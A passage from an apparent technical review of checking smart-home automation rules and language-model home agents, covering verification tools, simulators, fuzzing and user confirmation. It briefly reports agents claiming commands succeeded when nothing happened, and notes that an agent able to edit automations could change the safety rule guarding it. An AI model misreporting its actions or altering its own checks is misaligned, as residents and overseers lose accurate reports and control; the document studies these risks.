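Each of the 174 participants received three goals. For each goal, the researchers assigned a template at random and asked the participant to fill in the blanks from menus. The table gives the percentage who filled them in correctly. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

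| Template | Windows closed in the rain | Baby's room below 73 °F at night | Dryer off until 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| I always/never want __ | 98 | – | – |
| __ should always/never be active | 91 | 62 | – |
| __ should always/never be active while __ | 67 | 39 | 75 |
| __ and __ should always/never occur together | 37 | 7 | – |
| Whenever __ make sure that __ | – | 0 | 57 |
| __ should only/never happen when __ | – | – | 63 |
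| __ should always/never happen within __ after __ | – | – | 12 |

The range from 98% to zero reflects both the wording of the template and the difficulty of the goal. No participant filled in the "whenever" template correctly for the baby's room, where the goal was to maintain a state all night, yet "whenever" was among the most popular wordings when participants chose between finished properties. The household's window property needs the "while" template, which between 39% and 75% of participants filled in correctly. A tool that relied on residents to write this property would often get the wrong one. A language model could instead translate a resident's own words into a formula, although it might mistranslate them.

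People may also not think to write safety properties. In the survey, 92% of participants rated home safety as important, but fewer than 6% of the 174 mentioned it when they described what their own automations were for. Most mentioned comfort and convenience. McCall and colleagues suggest that people expect a smart home to be safe without setting out to automate safety. This supports providing a standard list of safety properties that residents can edit.

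Tools such as iRuler do not need a list because they search for patterns that are usually harmful. However, participants did not always object to these patterns. The least popular was a pair of rules that may act at the same time with opposite effects, but only 41% said they would always want to avoid it, and 31% said the same of loops. Some participants may not have understood the patterns, since only 37% could pick out a set of rules that formed a chain. Even so, many users would disagree with a tool that reported every pattern as a fault.

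The survey also tested what information a tool should give people who repair rules themselves. One set of rules closed the windows when rain began but did nothing if someone opened a window during the rain. It lacked a counterpart to Rule 5. When the tool reported only that a rule was missing, 19% of participants wrote the correct one. When it also showed the state in which the failure occurred, 50% did. With a full history of the events leading up to the failure, 20% did.

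### Applying the same properties to an agent

The formula G(*away* → ¬*open*) is false if the window is ever open while *away* is true, whether Rule 1, a resident using a phone or a home agent opened it. A property written for hand-built rules therefore applies unchanged to an agent's one-off commands, scheduled workflows and standing rules.

Repairs carry over less completely. A tool can narrow the condition of a standing rule that an agent wrote, but a one-off command has no condition to narrow. Rule 5 still helps because it triggers whenever the window opens, whatever the cause. AutoTap produces such rules because its model includes people opening windows by hand, and an agent's command is the same kind of event. TAPFixer focuses on faults in the rules and leaves unpredictable events, such as people operating devices, to runtime guards.

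Rule 5 also has weaknesses against an agent. An agent that tells the window to open and then sees it closed again may conclude that the command failed and repeat it. If the agent has permission to update automations, it could also change Rule 5, so the check would have to run again after every edit.

An agent is harder to model than a rule because a language model may respond differently to the same request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents' behaviour, notes that this randomness breaks the assumptions of classical model checking. A checker can avoid the problem by assuming that the agent could issue any possible command, but it will then raise many false alarms. *SENTINEL* (2025) instead tests temporal-logic formulas on sampled runs of agents in simulated environments, which can reveal violations but gives no guarantee about other runs.

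The model of the home can be wrong too. TAPFixer covers nine physical quantities, with rates its developers estimated from earlier studies and a few homes. It assumes, for example, that a heater takes 10 to 15 minutes to warm a room by 1 °C, and that no device affects a motion sensor. A checker that assumes an empty house has no motion would miss the path from Ozmen and colleagues' robot vacuum to the unlocked door, even if it checked the right property. A checker that allows the sensor to react at any time would still find that path.

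Ignoring the cause of a change is also a drawback when the cause matters. If a resident on the way home asks the agent to open the window to air the bedroom, the command breaks the window property just as a burglar's would, and Rule 5 closes the window again. To allow the resident's command but not the burglar's, the property would have to refer to who made the request, which the states of the window and the house do not include.

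## Letting a language model write both the rules and the checks

AutoTap and TAPFixer need someone to write the safety properties, and developers of older checkers also had to write the code that models the home. A language model can do much of this work and generate the rules as well. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a system, *AutoIoT*, that uses one this way. A resident supplies photographs of the devices, and AutoIoT returns rules that it has checked for conflicts.

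### How AutoIoT works

1. AutoIoT lists the home's devices from photographs or screenshots of the control app. A language model adds each device's possible states and actions from its manual.
2. The model receives this list and the resident's preferences, which can be as vague as wanting the home to be more comfortable in the morning. It also receives definitions of four kinds of conflict, which it should avoid. It returns a list of rules.
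3. The model describes the devices, the rules and the home's starting state in code.
4. Maude, an existing tool for formal modelling, searches the states that the rules can reach from that starting state and looks for conflicts.
5. If Maude finds a conflict, the model receives a description of it and rewrites the rules. Otherwise the rules are ready to install.

The third step failed at first. When the model wrote Maude directly, it made many syntax errors, probably because it had seen little Maude in training. Cheng and colleagues then gave it a template with three Python functions, one to define a device, one to define the change that a rule makes, and one to set the starting state. The model writes calls to these functions, and ordinary software translates them into Maude.

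The researchers illustrate each kind of conflict with a pair of rules.

| Conflict | One rule | Another rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | No motion: turn the desk lamp off | 20:00: turn the desk lamp on | The lamp gets opposite commands |
| Environment | Below 5 °C: turn the heater on | Humidity above 80%: open the windows | The open windows let out the heat |
| State cascading | Motion: turn the light on | The light turns on: turn the speaker off | Motion silences the speaker |
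| State-environment cascading | Above 30 °C: cool the room to 24 °C | Below 25 °C: turn the heater on | The cooling sets off the heater |

If a standing rule started the heater in the example household, its effect on Rule 1 would be a state-environment cascading conflict.

The definitions are broad. Two rules have a state conflict if they leave a device in incompatible states, and the formula does not include when the rules run. Taken literally, it counts a rule that turns the heater on at 17:00 and another that turns it off at 19:00 as a conflict, although the second rule is the kind of reversal people often forget to write. The definitions of cascading also include chains that a resident set up on purpose.

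### AutoIoT's ten-rule test

Cheng and colleagues mainly measured speed. The model took about 20 to 42 seconds to write the code for the check, depending on the number of devices, while Maude's search took milliseconds.

The researchers also ran a case study of AutoIoT with ten devices on Xiaomi's Mi Home platform. The model Qwen 2.5 wrote ten rules, Maude found no conflicts, and the researchers concluded that the rules were conflict-free. They did not plant conflicts to see whether AutoIoT would find them, so a check that always reported no conflicts would have given the same result.

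Two of the rules may conflict. One turns the desk lamp off when a presence sensor detects nobody, and the other makes the same lamp brighter when the door sensor activates. A resident who walks out of the presence sensor's range and opens the door could trigger both within seconds, which looks much like the state conflict in the table. The paper does not explain why Maude reported no conflicts.

The first of these rules is also faulty on its own, because it uses a presence sensor in the bedroom to control a lamp in the living room. The lamp could go off while someone was reading beside it. A check for conflicts between rules would miss this, because a single rule causes the problem.

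### Warnings, searches and graphs

Some later designs use a language model instead of a formal check to assess each new rule. In *SecureTAP*, Di Serio, Gallo and Paternò (2025) built a chatbot that turns a request into a rule and then passes the rule to a dedicated instance of GPT-4o. The instructions for that instance cover six kinds of risk: manipulation by an attacker, network threats, weak authentication, conflicts between rules, mistakes in the user's settings, and unsafe interactions between devices. When it detects a risk, SecureTAP explains the problem in ordinary language and suggests a safer rule. It checks the rule again after any change.

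In one of the researchers' examples, a rule opens the windows above 30 °C. SecureTAP warned that this might happen while nobody is home and suggested adding a presence condition. Rule 1 in the example household has the same fault, so SecureTAP would probably flag it without anyone stating a window property. But the suggested condition is only one of the three repairs that the property requires.

Fifteen people wrote rules before and after using SecureTAP. At first, only one included a safety condition in a rule for ventilating a hot house. Afterwards ten did, although some conditions were incomplete or inaccurate. On a second task, turning off the lights and lowering the blinds in an empty house, the number rose only from one to three. The participants had practised a window rule with SecureTAP but not a blinds rule, so they may have remembered specific advice more than they learned to look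 for risks. The study also had no comparison group.

Di Serio and colleagues did not measure how many risks SecureTAP finds or misses, but they noticed that it sometimes gave too many warnings, even after users had added safety conditions. Their last task contained a conflict between two rules. One opens the kitchen window for 20 minutes when there is smoke, and the other closes any window ten minutes after someone opens it, if they open it after 20:00. If the second rule also applies to windows opened by other rules, the window would close after ten minutes instead of 20 when there is smoke at 21:00. The paper does not report whether SecureTAP flagged this conflict. Some participants asked for better handling of rule conflicts.

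A proof-of-concept prototype for SmartThings, presented in March 2026, focuses on conflicts with rules already in the home. It uses semantic search, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Before installing a new rule, the prototype looks for existing rules that contradict it, have overlapping conditions or make its timing illogical. Its developers showed that it could detect all three kinds of problem, but they did not measure how many conflicts it misses.

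Semantic search works best for finding rules about the same device. A search for rules similar to "turn on the heater at 16:50" might not return "if the bedroom rises above 25 °C, open the window", because the two have little in common.

A graph can record the physical link between them. Marghalani's master's thesis from June 2026, *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Conflict Detection and Resolution*, presents SHGRAG, which stores devices, rules and their interactions as a network. A program could follow the links from the heater to the bedroom temperature, Rule 1 and the window, and give all of this to a language model. The model then identifies conflicts, explains them and recommends repairs, while the resident makes the final decision. On a smart-building testbed, SHGRAG detected conflicts better than a language model alone, but the thesis's abstract does not give the size of the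 improvement.

A model's check can also be much narrower. In *FARM* (2026), a system that generates trigger-action rules, a language model scores each rule from 0 to 1. The score is based on whether the trigger supplies suitable data for the action, whether any required field is empty and whether the rule can run. If the score is below 0.5, FARM tries another trigger or action. A rule that opens a window in an empty house could pass, because it is complete and runs without errors.

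### How well models find and fix faults

In *Cracking IoT Security*, Quantrill, Khajehnouri and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models detect rule interactions. They gave five models sets of openHAB rules and compared the models' answers with human-validated results. They also changed the rules' form to see whether the models would still recognise the problems.

The models did fairly well on threats that involve actions or conditions. They did worse when they had to follow a connection across several rules, especially in the altered sets, and none was consistently reliable. A conventional tool that applies fixed logical steps performed steadily on both sets. The validated answers came from oHIT, an existing analysis tool, and this may have favoured the conventional approach. The five models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind those of late 2026,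 so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model can detect.

Repairing a known fault is a different task because the model does not have to discover that something is wrong. Monisha and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of LLMs in predicting fixes of Configuration bugs*, took 21 of the 129 faulty automations that Anik and colleagues collected from the Home Assistant forum. They gave three models a list of eight repair strategies and asked each model to choose one and write the corrected code. They did this with four sets of information. The table shows the number of correct repairs out of 21.

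| Information given to the model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's description of the problem | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Description and faulty code | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Description, code and diagnosis | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Diagnosis only | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The information in the second row is closest to what a resident could provide. GPT-4 used it to repair two-thirds of the automations, while the YAML checkers in the earlier study had repaired none of the full 129. The diagnoses in the third row, such as "missing a %} at the end", reveal much of the answer.

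The paper's headline figures are higher because they use different denominators. GPT-4's 93% success rate means it wrote correct code in 14 of the 15 cases where it had first chosen the right strategy. Monisha and Bharadwaj did not assess its code in the other six cases, and some of that code may have worked. Their abstract also reports that GPT-4 and Claude were both 80% accurate at choosing a strategy from the description and code, but the detailed results never show both models reaching 80% when given the same information.

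These are mostly errors in a single file, and the user has already noticed them. The results do not show whether a model would detect a rule that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

### Translating into formal code

If a model is unreliable at tracing interactions, it can translate the rules into formal code and leave the tracing to a solver. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (Fang, Liu and Xing, 2026) measured how accurately models translate. Its tool, LL-Verifier, analyses protocols, mostly those that smart devices use to establish who may control them. These differ from home automation rules, but the method is close to AutoIoT's. A model writes in a restricted language with ready-made types for users, devices and events, and software converts the result into Maude.

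On 29 protocols, LL-Verifier modelled 96.8% of the rules correctly but only 64.3% of the properties. It could check 65.5% of the known flaws without human help, and the remaining models needed an average of 2.3 corrections each. In a comparison on three protocols, the restricted language covered all 44 rules, while language models writing Maude directly covered 27, and their code often failed to run.

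The gap between rules and properties matters because a wrong property can make a faulty system pass, which gives nobody a reason to look for the error. A wrongly translated rule may at least produce a violation that a person can investigate.

*Description-Guided Intermediate Representations* (Jang, 2026) describes how the SmartThings Pet Care Assistant, a commercial product Samsung launched in September 2026, creates routines, which are SmartThings' standing rules. Claude Opus 5.5 designed a simplified format for routines and wrote the translator that converts it into working routines. In the running service, a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, writes each routine in this format. The translator checks the device's supported commands, units and permitted values, and then builds the routine.

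Jang tested the method on 100 requests, including 22 that the system should refuse. Average accuracy was 98%, compared with 85% when Flash-Lite wrote the platform's own format directly. Some test requests resembled those used in development, and Jang did not test the system in unfamiliar homes. Jang also tested each routine on its own, so a routine could count as correct and still conflict with another in the same home.

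### When the rule and the check share a mistake

A solver can prove that a rule satisfies a property, but not that the property matches the resident's request. If a model misreads the request and writes both the rule and the property, the proof can succeed even though the rule is wrong.

Suppose the example household still has its original three rules, and a resident says, "The bedroom window shouldn't be open when we're out." The resident means the whole time nobody is home, but the model takes "when we're out" to mean the moment the last person leaves. Let *leave* be true at that moment.

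| | What the resident meant | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The window is never open while nobody is home | Whenever the last resident leaves, the window is closed then or later |
| Formula | G(*away* → ¬*open*) | G(*leave* → F ¬*open*) |
| New rule | Not enough on its own | When the last resident leaves, while the window is open, close it |
| Result of the check | Fails, because Rule 1 can open the window later | Passes |

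The next day, the last resident leaves at 09:00 and the new rule closes the window. At 16:30 the agent turns on the heater, and at about 17:30 Rule 1 opens the window in the empty house. The property the model wrote still holds, because the window did close after the resident left. A faster or more thorough solver would also find that it holds.

AutoIoT has a slightly different weakness. Cheng and colleagues defined the four conflicts themselves, but the language model describes what each rule does. If the model fails to account for a heater warming the room, it may write a heating rule that triggers Rule 1 and also leave the warming out of the code for the check, so Maude would find no path from the heater to the window.

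Jang's development work produced a real case of a shared mistake. A language model had written test cases that each paired a request with the routine the system should produce. One request was to turn off a light after ten minutes without motion, but both the request and the expected routine used a dehumidifier as the motion sensor. A routine that repeated the mistake would have matched the expected answer and passed. The automated part of the process could not change expected answers. During a developer's later review, an AI analysis proposed using the living-room motion sensor, and the developer corrected both the request and the expected routine.

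So a model can sometimes find a shared mistake, particularly when it has independent information such as device specifications. Its corrections also need checking. In another of Jang's cases, a request set a threshold of "25 degrees", and the AI proposed changing it to 77 because the home's display was set to Fahrenheit. The developer rejected the change and decided that a number without a unit should use the unit in the device's specification.

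None of these studies measured how often a rule and its check share a mistake. Stronger models will probably misread fewer requests, but some requests have two reasonable meanings. Two instances of the same model may well choose the same meaning, so their agreement is weak evidence that the resident intended it.

### Making the check more independent

A fixed list of properties can catch some misreadings because people write it before the resident makes a request. If the list includes "no window is open while nobody is home", rules that could leave a window open in an empty home fail the check, whatever the model thought the resident meant. TAPFixer uses a fixed list of 53 properties. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) uses a fixed list of ten smart-home rules, and uses language models to simulate how residents interact with them. Neither study measured how many misread requests a fixed list would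 catch.

A list of this kind can only cover general hazards. If a resident asks for the porch light at six and the model writes a rule for every evening, the rule violates no safety property, even if the resident meant only that evening. The resident's intention appears only in the request.

A separate solver deals with errors in reasoning. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), which is not about homes, a language model writes a list of rules for a system that adjusts its own behaviour. PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, then calculates the worst case for each requirement. The list passes only if it meets every threshold on all the training problems. Because the language model is given the requirements, the check is more independent than one based on properties the model wrote itself. The conventional tool's steady performance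 in Quantrill and colleagues' test also supports using a solver to check reasoning. But a solver alone would not have helped with the bedroom window, because the formula itself was wrong.

The remaining option is to restate the rule so that the resident can spot a misreading. SecureTAP does this by listing the event, the condition and the action before it creates a rule. Di Serio and colleagues did not measure this step's effect separately from that of the warnings, and how well residents judge a restated rule is another question.

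A restatement such as "I'll keep the window closed when you're out" is as ambiguous as the request, whereas "When the last resident leaves, I'll close the window if it's open" shows how the model interpreted it. Adding that Rule 1 can still open the window later would help more, but the system would have to find that interaction first.

A model can also describe a rule wrongly. Jang's method has a model describe existing routines in ordinary language, keeping triggers separate from conditions. Software checks the format of these descriptions and looks for leftover technical terms, but Jang notes that these checks do not guarantee that a description preserves everything the routine does. A platform could avoid this error by using fixed templates to generate the description from the stored rule, so that the resident would read what the platform will run without the model interpreting it a second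 time.

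## Rehearsing actions in a simulated home

Even with an exact description of a rule, the resident must work out what it will do in the home. A simulation can show the result in advance. *SimuHome* presents a simulator for testing home agents and suggests that agents could also use it to try out their plans before controlling real devices.

### How SimuHome works

SimuHome's 17 device types follow Matter, an industry standard for how smart home devices communicate and operate. The simulator enforces the order in which real devices accept commands, so an agent has to turn on an air conditioner before it can set the fan speed. Each room has four environmental variables: temperature, humidity, light level and air quality.

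The simulator advances time in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step it adds up the effects of all the running devices, so two air conditioners cool a room faster than one. The same starting state and the same actions always produce the same result. The simulator normally runs in real time, but it can fast-forward to a later moment, so a tester can see the result of an evening's workflow right away.

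The benchmark built on this simulator has 600 episodes, each with one request in one simulated home. The episodes cover six kinds of request, with 50 possible and 50 impossible examples of each. A request may be impossible because a device is missing, a device is already running at full power, or the requested times contradict each other.

When a request should change the home, the simulator compares the final state with a stored goal. For scheduled actions, it first advances the simulated time to the time in the goal. The agent must also have looked up the devices in the right room, so a lucky guess doesn't pass. When a request is impossible, a language model judges whether the agent recognised the problem and told the user.

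### Why scheduling was hardest

SimuHome's developers tested 18 models, including two they had fine-tuned. The table gives success rates, as percentages, for the best model without extended reasoning (GPT-4.1) and the best with it (GPT-5.1). The last two columns give the average time per possible request.

| Request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible | GPT-4.1, seconds | GPT-5.1, seconds |
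|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a state | 98 | 82 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 36 |
| Infer a need, as in "It feels too sticky" | 44 | 44 | 80 | 50 | 24 | 109 |
| Set a named device | 84 | 88 | 86 | 92 | 23 | 79 |
| Act at a given time | 50 | 12 | 60 | 100 | 27 | 121 |
| Act when a device finishes | 46 | 34 | 72 | 92 | 29 | 135 |
| Coordinate two or more running devices | 34 | 32 | 56 | 44 | 30 | 113 |

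The newest of these models dates from late 2025, so current ones probably score higher. Extended reasoning helped a great deal when a request involved one future moment, but coordinating several devices remained difficult, and this pattern is more informative than the scores.

The developers consider GPT-5.1 too slow for real-time use. That is a fair objection when someone is waiting for a light to turn on, but the delay matters much less for a workflow due to run in an hour, which is the kind of request where the extra reasoning helped most.

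GPT-4.1 failed 85 of the 150 feasible scheduling requests. The developers attributed 34 of these failures to a wrong device or command, 21 to miscalculated times and 16 to faulty plans. It also failed 111 of the 150 impossible requests. In 95 of those, it did not detect the contradiction and proceeded with the request.

Scheduling commands is difficult partly because of the tools. When an agent sends an invalid command directly to a device, it gets an error message immediately. In over 40% of the successful episodes with named devices, the agent first made an invalid call and then corrected it. An agent that schedules a command gets no immediate error message, so it can't correct mistakes this way.

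### What "done" means for a scheduled workflow

To schedule a workflow, the agent sends SimuHome a start time and an ordered list of commands. The simulator confirms that it has registered the workflow but does not check whether the commands will succeed. If a command fails at the scheduled time, the agent receives no error.

Suppose the example household's agent schedules a new heater temperature for 16:50 but forgets the command that turns the heater on. SimuHome would register this workflow like any other. The agent replies "Done", the setting fails at 16:50, and the resident comes home to a cold bedroom. In the smartwatch reports from September 2026, Gemini claimed to have carried out commands when nothing had happened, whereas here the agent did register the workflow. It could accurately say "I've scheduled the heater for 16:50", but "The bedroom will be warm by six" would be an unchecked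 prediction.

The developers chose this design because real platforms work the same way, and a home can change between planning and execution. This is a good reason not to promise success in advance, but it does not explain why the agent should get no feedback after a failure. Two of their experiments suggest that withholding this feedback does harm.

In the first experiment, the simulator prompted GPT-4.1 every five minutes until the workflow ran, then asked it to check the home. The model could inspect every device and cancel or replace the workflow, but it recovered from only 7 of its 85 failures. In the second experiment, a simulated user told the model that the device was not in the expected state, and it recovered from 52. GPT-4.1 could often repair a failed workflow once it was told about the failure, but it rarely detected one by itself.

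The second figure is an upper limit because the notice came from software that had access to the correct outcome. A real platform could report that a command had returned an error, but not that a light had come on an hour later than the resident wanted.

### The example household, minute by minute

The released version of SimuHome cannot run the example household. It has blinds but no openable window or lock, and agents have no tool for creating standing rules. Its developers describe how to add a window that exchanges heat with the outdoors. The run below applies SimuHome's step-by-step method by hand, with one-minute steps and the household's three rules.

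The heater adds 1 °C every ten minutes, as before. If we assume that the open window removes 3 °C in the same time, the bedroom cools by 2 °C every ten minutes with the heater on.

| Time | Bedroom | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 16:30 | 19.0 °C | The agent turns on the heater in the empty house |
| 17:00 | 22.0 °C | The heater is on and the window is closed |
| 17:30 | 25.0 °C | Nothing yet, because Rule 1 needs a temperature above 25 °C |
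| 17:31 | 25.1 °C | Rule 1 opens the window |
| 17:45 | 22.3 °C | The heater is still on and the window is still open |
| 18:00 | 19.3 °C | The resident arrives, and Rule 3 unlocks the front door |

The house is open for 29 minutes. If the simulation used steps of 0.1 seconds and recorded temperature in hundredths of a degree, as SimuHome does, the window would open six seconds after 17:30.

A check at 16:31 would show the heater on, so the command would count as a success. But the full run ends with the bedroom at about 19 °C, when the resident had asked for 26 °C. The agent could detect the fault here by comparing the result with the resident's request, even if nobody had written a safety property about windows.

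The agent can then try other plans. Stopping the heater at exactly 25 °C keeps the window closed in the simulation but leaves no margin for a sensor that reads slightly high, so 24 °C is safer.

### How the answer depends on the room

The run gives precise times, but their accuracy depends on the heating rate. The next table shows the results at other rates, for both the immediate command and the workflow that starts at 16:50. It lists when the bedroom reaches 25 °C, just before the window opens, and how long the house is then open before 18:00.

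| Time to warm by 1 °C | Heater on at 16:30 | Heater on at 16:50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 17:18, open for 42 minutes | 17:38, open for 22 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 17:30, open for 30 minutes | 17:50, open for 10 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 17:42, open for 18 minutes | 18:02, resident already home |
| 15 minutes | 18:00, resident already home | 18:20, resident already home |

The 16:30 command either leaves the house open for half an hour or never opens the window in an empty house, depending on which end of TAPFixer's assumed range of 10 to 15 minutes applies.

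The shape of the warming matters as well as the rate. A real room loses more heat as it gets warmer, and SimuHome includes a simple version of this effect. If *T* is the current temperature, *h* is the heat that devices add in one step and *b* is the temperature at which the room settles without them, the simulator calculates:

*T*₁ = *T* + *h*

*T*₂ = *T*₁ + 0.00002 × (*b* − *T*₁)

*T*₂ is the temperature at the next step. At each step, the second line moves the room temperature slightly closer to its settling temperature, closing about 1.2% of the gap per minute.

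Suppose the bedroom settles at 19 °C with the heater off, and the heater again supplies enough heat to warm it by 1 °C every ten minutes if no heat is lost. After ten minutes, the bedroom has warmed by 0.94 °C instead of 1 °C, a difference that many household sensors would miss. But it reaches only 24.5 °C by 18:00, passes 25 °C at 18:16, and would level off at about 27.3 °C. On this model the 16:30 command is safe, though the resident comes home to a cooler room than they asked for.

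SimuHome's developers intended these equations for testing agents, not for accurate physics, and all the constants are adjustable. An agent that used them to decide whether a real window would open would first need to fit them to the house, preferably using temperature readings from several full afternoons, because ten minutes of data could not distinguish the two models above.

### One run, exhaustive search and fuzzing

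A single rehearsal from 16:30 to 18:00 simulates 54,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, but only one course of events. The resident arrives on time, nobody else comes or goes, and the room warms at the expected rate. A model checker can check every arrival time its model allows. It would show that both heating plans can leave the window open in an empty house, but not how likely this is.

Fuzzing is a compromise between the two. A program called a fuzzer runs the system many times with varied inputs and looks for runs that fail. Suppose a fuzzer varies the heating rate evenly between 10 and 15 minutes per degree and the resident's arrival evenly between 17:45 and 18:30. The 16:30 command then opens the window in an empty house in about 92% of runs, and the 16:50 workflow does so in about 56%. The workflow would have passed a single rehearsal at 12 minutes per degree with the resident on time, but only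 by two minutes. The percentages depend on the chosen ranges, but the agent can tell from them that passing that rehearsal depended on luck.

A temporal-logic formula can guide the search for violations. *Linear-time Temporal Logic guided Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) applies this idea to ordinary C and C++ programs. The paper notes that people commonly use model checkers to find bugs. A fuzzer that finds violations quickly can be a good substitute for that purpose, though it cannot prove that none remain.

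HAFuzz, a tool presented at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, applies this idea to home automation. According to *Temporal Specification Oriented Fuzzing for Trigger-Action-Programming Smart Home Integrations*, it typically detects a violation within 50 milliseconds per set of connected rules, faster than conventional model checking. Its developers tested it on 3,343 temporal-logic properties, which included properties written by people and variations on them generated by a language model.

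At that speed, a check could run before a one-off command without the resident noticing, whereas TAPFixer is too slow. However, HAFuzz takes 50 milliseconds to find a violation when there is one. If a set of rules has none, a fuzzer can keep trying new runs indefinitely, so someone has to decide when to stop it.

Fuzzers also differ in what they vary. Wan, Dai and Sun vary the environment, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to choose changes that are more likely to expose problems between rules. *From Ideal to Real*, the November 2026 paper with a fixed list of ten policies, varies residents' behaviour by having a language model play the residents.

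Its simulated home is one room with seven devices, including a heater and a window. Outdoor temperature and humidity come from six years of readings at a weather station in Natick, Massachusetts. Every 30 simulated minutes, the language model receives the time, the sensor readings and the device states, and decides how to set each device. A checker tests the ten policies every simulated minute.

The home broke only four of the ten policies without a language model, and every policy became more likely to fail with one. The example household's window property, "Window should be closed when the home mode is away", was among the three that failed most. Failure is measured as a share of minutes, so one long violation can count for more than several short ones. By the same measure, the example household breaks its property for about a third of the time between 16:30 and 18:00.

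The researchers attribute these violations to realistic, unpredictable human behaviour. They may also be mistakes by the models, Vicuna and Llama 2, which are both several generations old. The prompt used 1 to mean "on" for most devices but "closed" for the window. One sample answer given to the models also contained errors, such as treating a room at 0 °C as if it had reached 16 °C. The researchers did not compare the models' choices with those of real residents.

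The experiment is more convincing as a test of home agents, because a model that reads sensor values and sets devices is doing a home agent's job, whatever role the prompt assigns it. The same setup could test a current agent against the ten policies, with separate software simulating the residents. *Simulating the Resident* (Jüttner, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model personas to generate daily schedules that a simulated home can execute. These schedules could supply the arrivals and departures.

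### Whether simulated results hold on real devices

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, tested how well SimuHome's verdicts match what happens in a real home. They ran matching commands in SimuHome and on real lights controlled by Home Assistant, and filmed the lights. SimuHome marked all 240 single-light trials as passed. In 42 of them, the camera showed that the real light had not yet changed when it was checked, a fraction of a second after the command. Once the lights had settled, all 240 trials passed.

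SimuHome's own scores also depend on when the simulator checks the result. GPT-4.1 often told lights to fade over two or three seconds, and the simulator checked them before they had finished. When the simulator waited three seconds before checking, GPT-4.1's success rate on inferred needs rose from 44% to 62%.

Errors of less than a second do not matter for the bedroom window. But lights are an easy case, because they settle almost instantly and do not depend on the weather. Zhan and colleagues did not test heating, where the answer for the example household changes by half an hour or more depending on the room model.

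Some of their other findings are more worrying for rehearsal. A simulation has to start from the home's current state, but the recorded state may be wrong. When someone turned on a television without using the smart home system, the system still showed it as off for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest measurements. A door sensor recorded 85 changes when the door opened and closed 20 times, instead of the expected 40. A rehearsal that assumed one event per opening would miss rules that fire twice.

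Running the plan in a second simulator may not catch errors that the first one misses. Zhan and colleagues compared SimuHome with another simulator, S5-HES, on 160 of the light trials. The two gave the same result in every trial that both could check, and both passed the cases that failed on the real lights.

### Whether rehearsal helps an agent

SimuHome proposes making the simulator part of the agent. Before acting in the real home, the agent would run its plan in the simulator, look at the future states and revise the plan if necessary. It would repeat the simulation from time to time, because a workflow that was valid at registration can fail if something else changes. SimuHome does not test this design, and no published study appears to have measured it on a home agent as of December 2026.

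Later projects have used simulated homes for other purposes. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) uses SimuHome's simulator to score agents that receive images and sounds from the home. *HomeFlow* (2026) follows the developers' other suggestion by training agents inside a simulator, and uses the same simulated environment as *SMH-Bench*. In *Enhancing Sustainability in Smart Home Management with Automation Simulations and Green Suggestions*, Guizzardi, Barricelli and Fogli simulate automations that residents have written and warn them if the combined power use could overload the home.

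Researchers in other fields already rehearse agents' actions in simulation. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, which copies the current state of a laboratory's equipment and runs the agent's commands on the copy before any physical action. *TwinGridShield* (2026) does the same for power grids, testing one proposed action at a time. Both rely on a detailed model of the equipment, which few households have.

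The closest measurement for household tasks comes from simulated kitchens. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran the plans in software that tracks the state of every object. They studied latent failures, which do not stop the plan but spoil the result or create a danger. Leaving the oven on is both a latent failure and a missing reversal.

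In one version, the prompt told the model to predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. The table shows the average number of failures per plan for GPT-5.4. An immediate failure is an action that cannot run, such as slicing a lemon without holding a knife.

| Method | Immediate failures | Latent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plan written directly | 1.75 | 1.11 |
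| Predict state changes only | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for hazards only | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Predict, check and revise | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Act step by step, with state updates from the software (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 |

The full method cut latent failures by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6, but smaller models benefited less. Step-by-step feedback almost eliminated immediate failures but made latent failures more common. This happened because the software flagged only actions that could not run, and the extra steps created more opportunities for hidden errors.

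The model rehearsed actions in its own reasoning, without a separate simulator, and the setting was a kitchen rather than a heated bedroom. But the second and third rows bear directly on the proposal for SimuHome, because keeping track of the state did not help with latent failures unless the model also looked for hazards. Even in a perfect simulation, an agent could watch the bedroom pass 25 °C and the window open, and still approve the plan if it checked only that the heater was on. It would need to check the whole run against the resident's request and a list of safety properties.

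## Asking the user before acting

If a simulation shows that heating the bedroom will open the window, the home agent can drop the plan, change it or ask the resident. A clarifying question, such as "Tonight only, or every evening?", catches different errors than a request for confirmation, such as "Turn on the bedroom heater?"

| What goes wrong | Clarification | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The request has two readings, such as "when I'm out" | Yes, if the agent notices both | Only if the message shows which reading the agent chose |
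| The resident gave no off time | Yes | Only if the resident notices that the plan has none |
| The agent picks the wrong device or value | No, because nothing seemed unclear | Yes, if the message names it |
| The agent creates the same workflow twice | No | Yes |
| The action sets off an existing rule | No | Only if a check has found the effect |
| The resident wrongly assumes that the door relocks itself | Only if the agent suspects this | Only if the message mentions that the door will stay unlocked |
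| An intruder gives the command | No | Only if the question reaches a resident by another route |

The agent can ask the resident to clarify a request only if it recognises that the request is unclear. When it asks the resident to confirm a plan, the resident has to recognise any mistake, so the message has to include the part of the plan that contains it.

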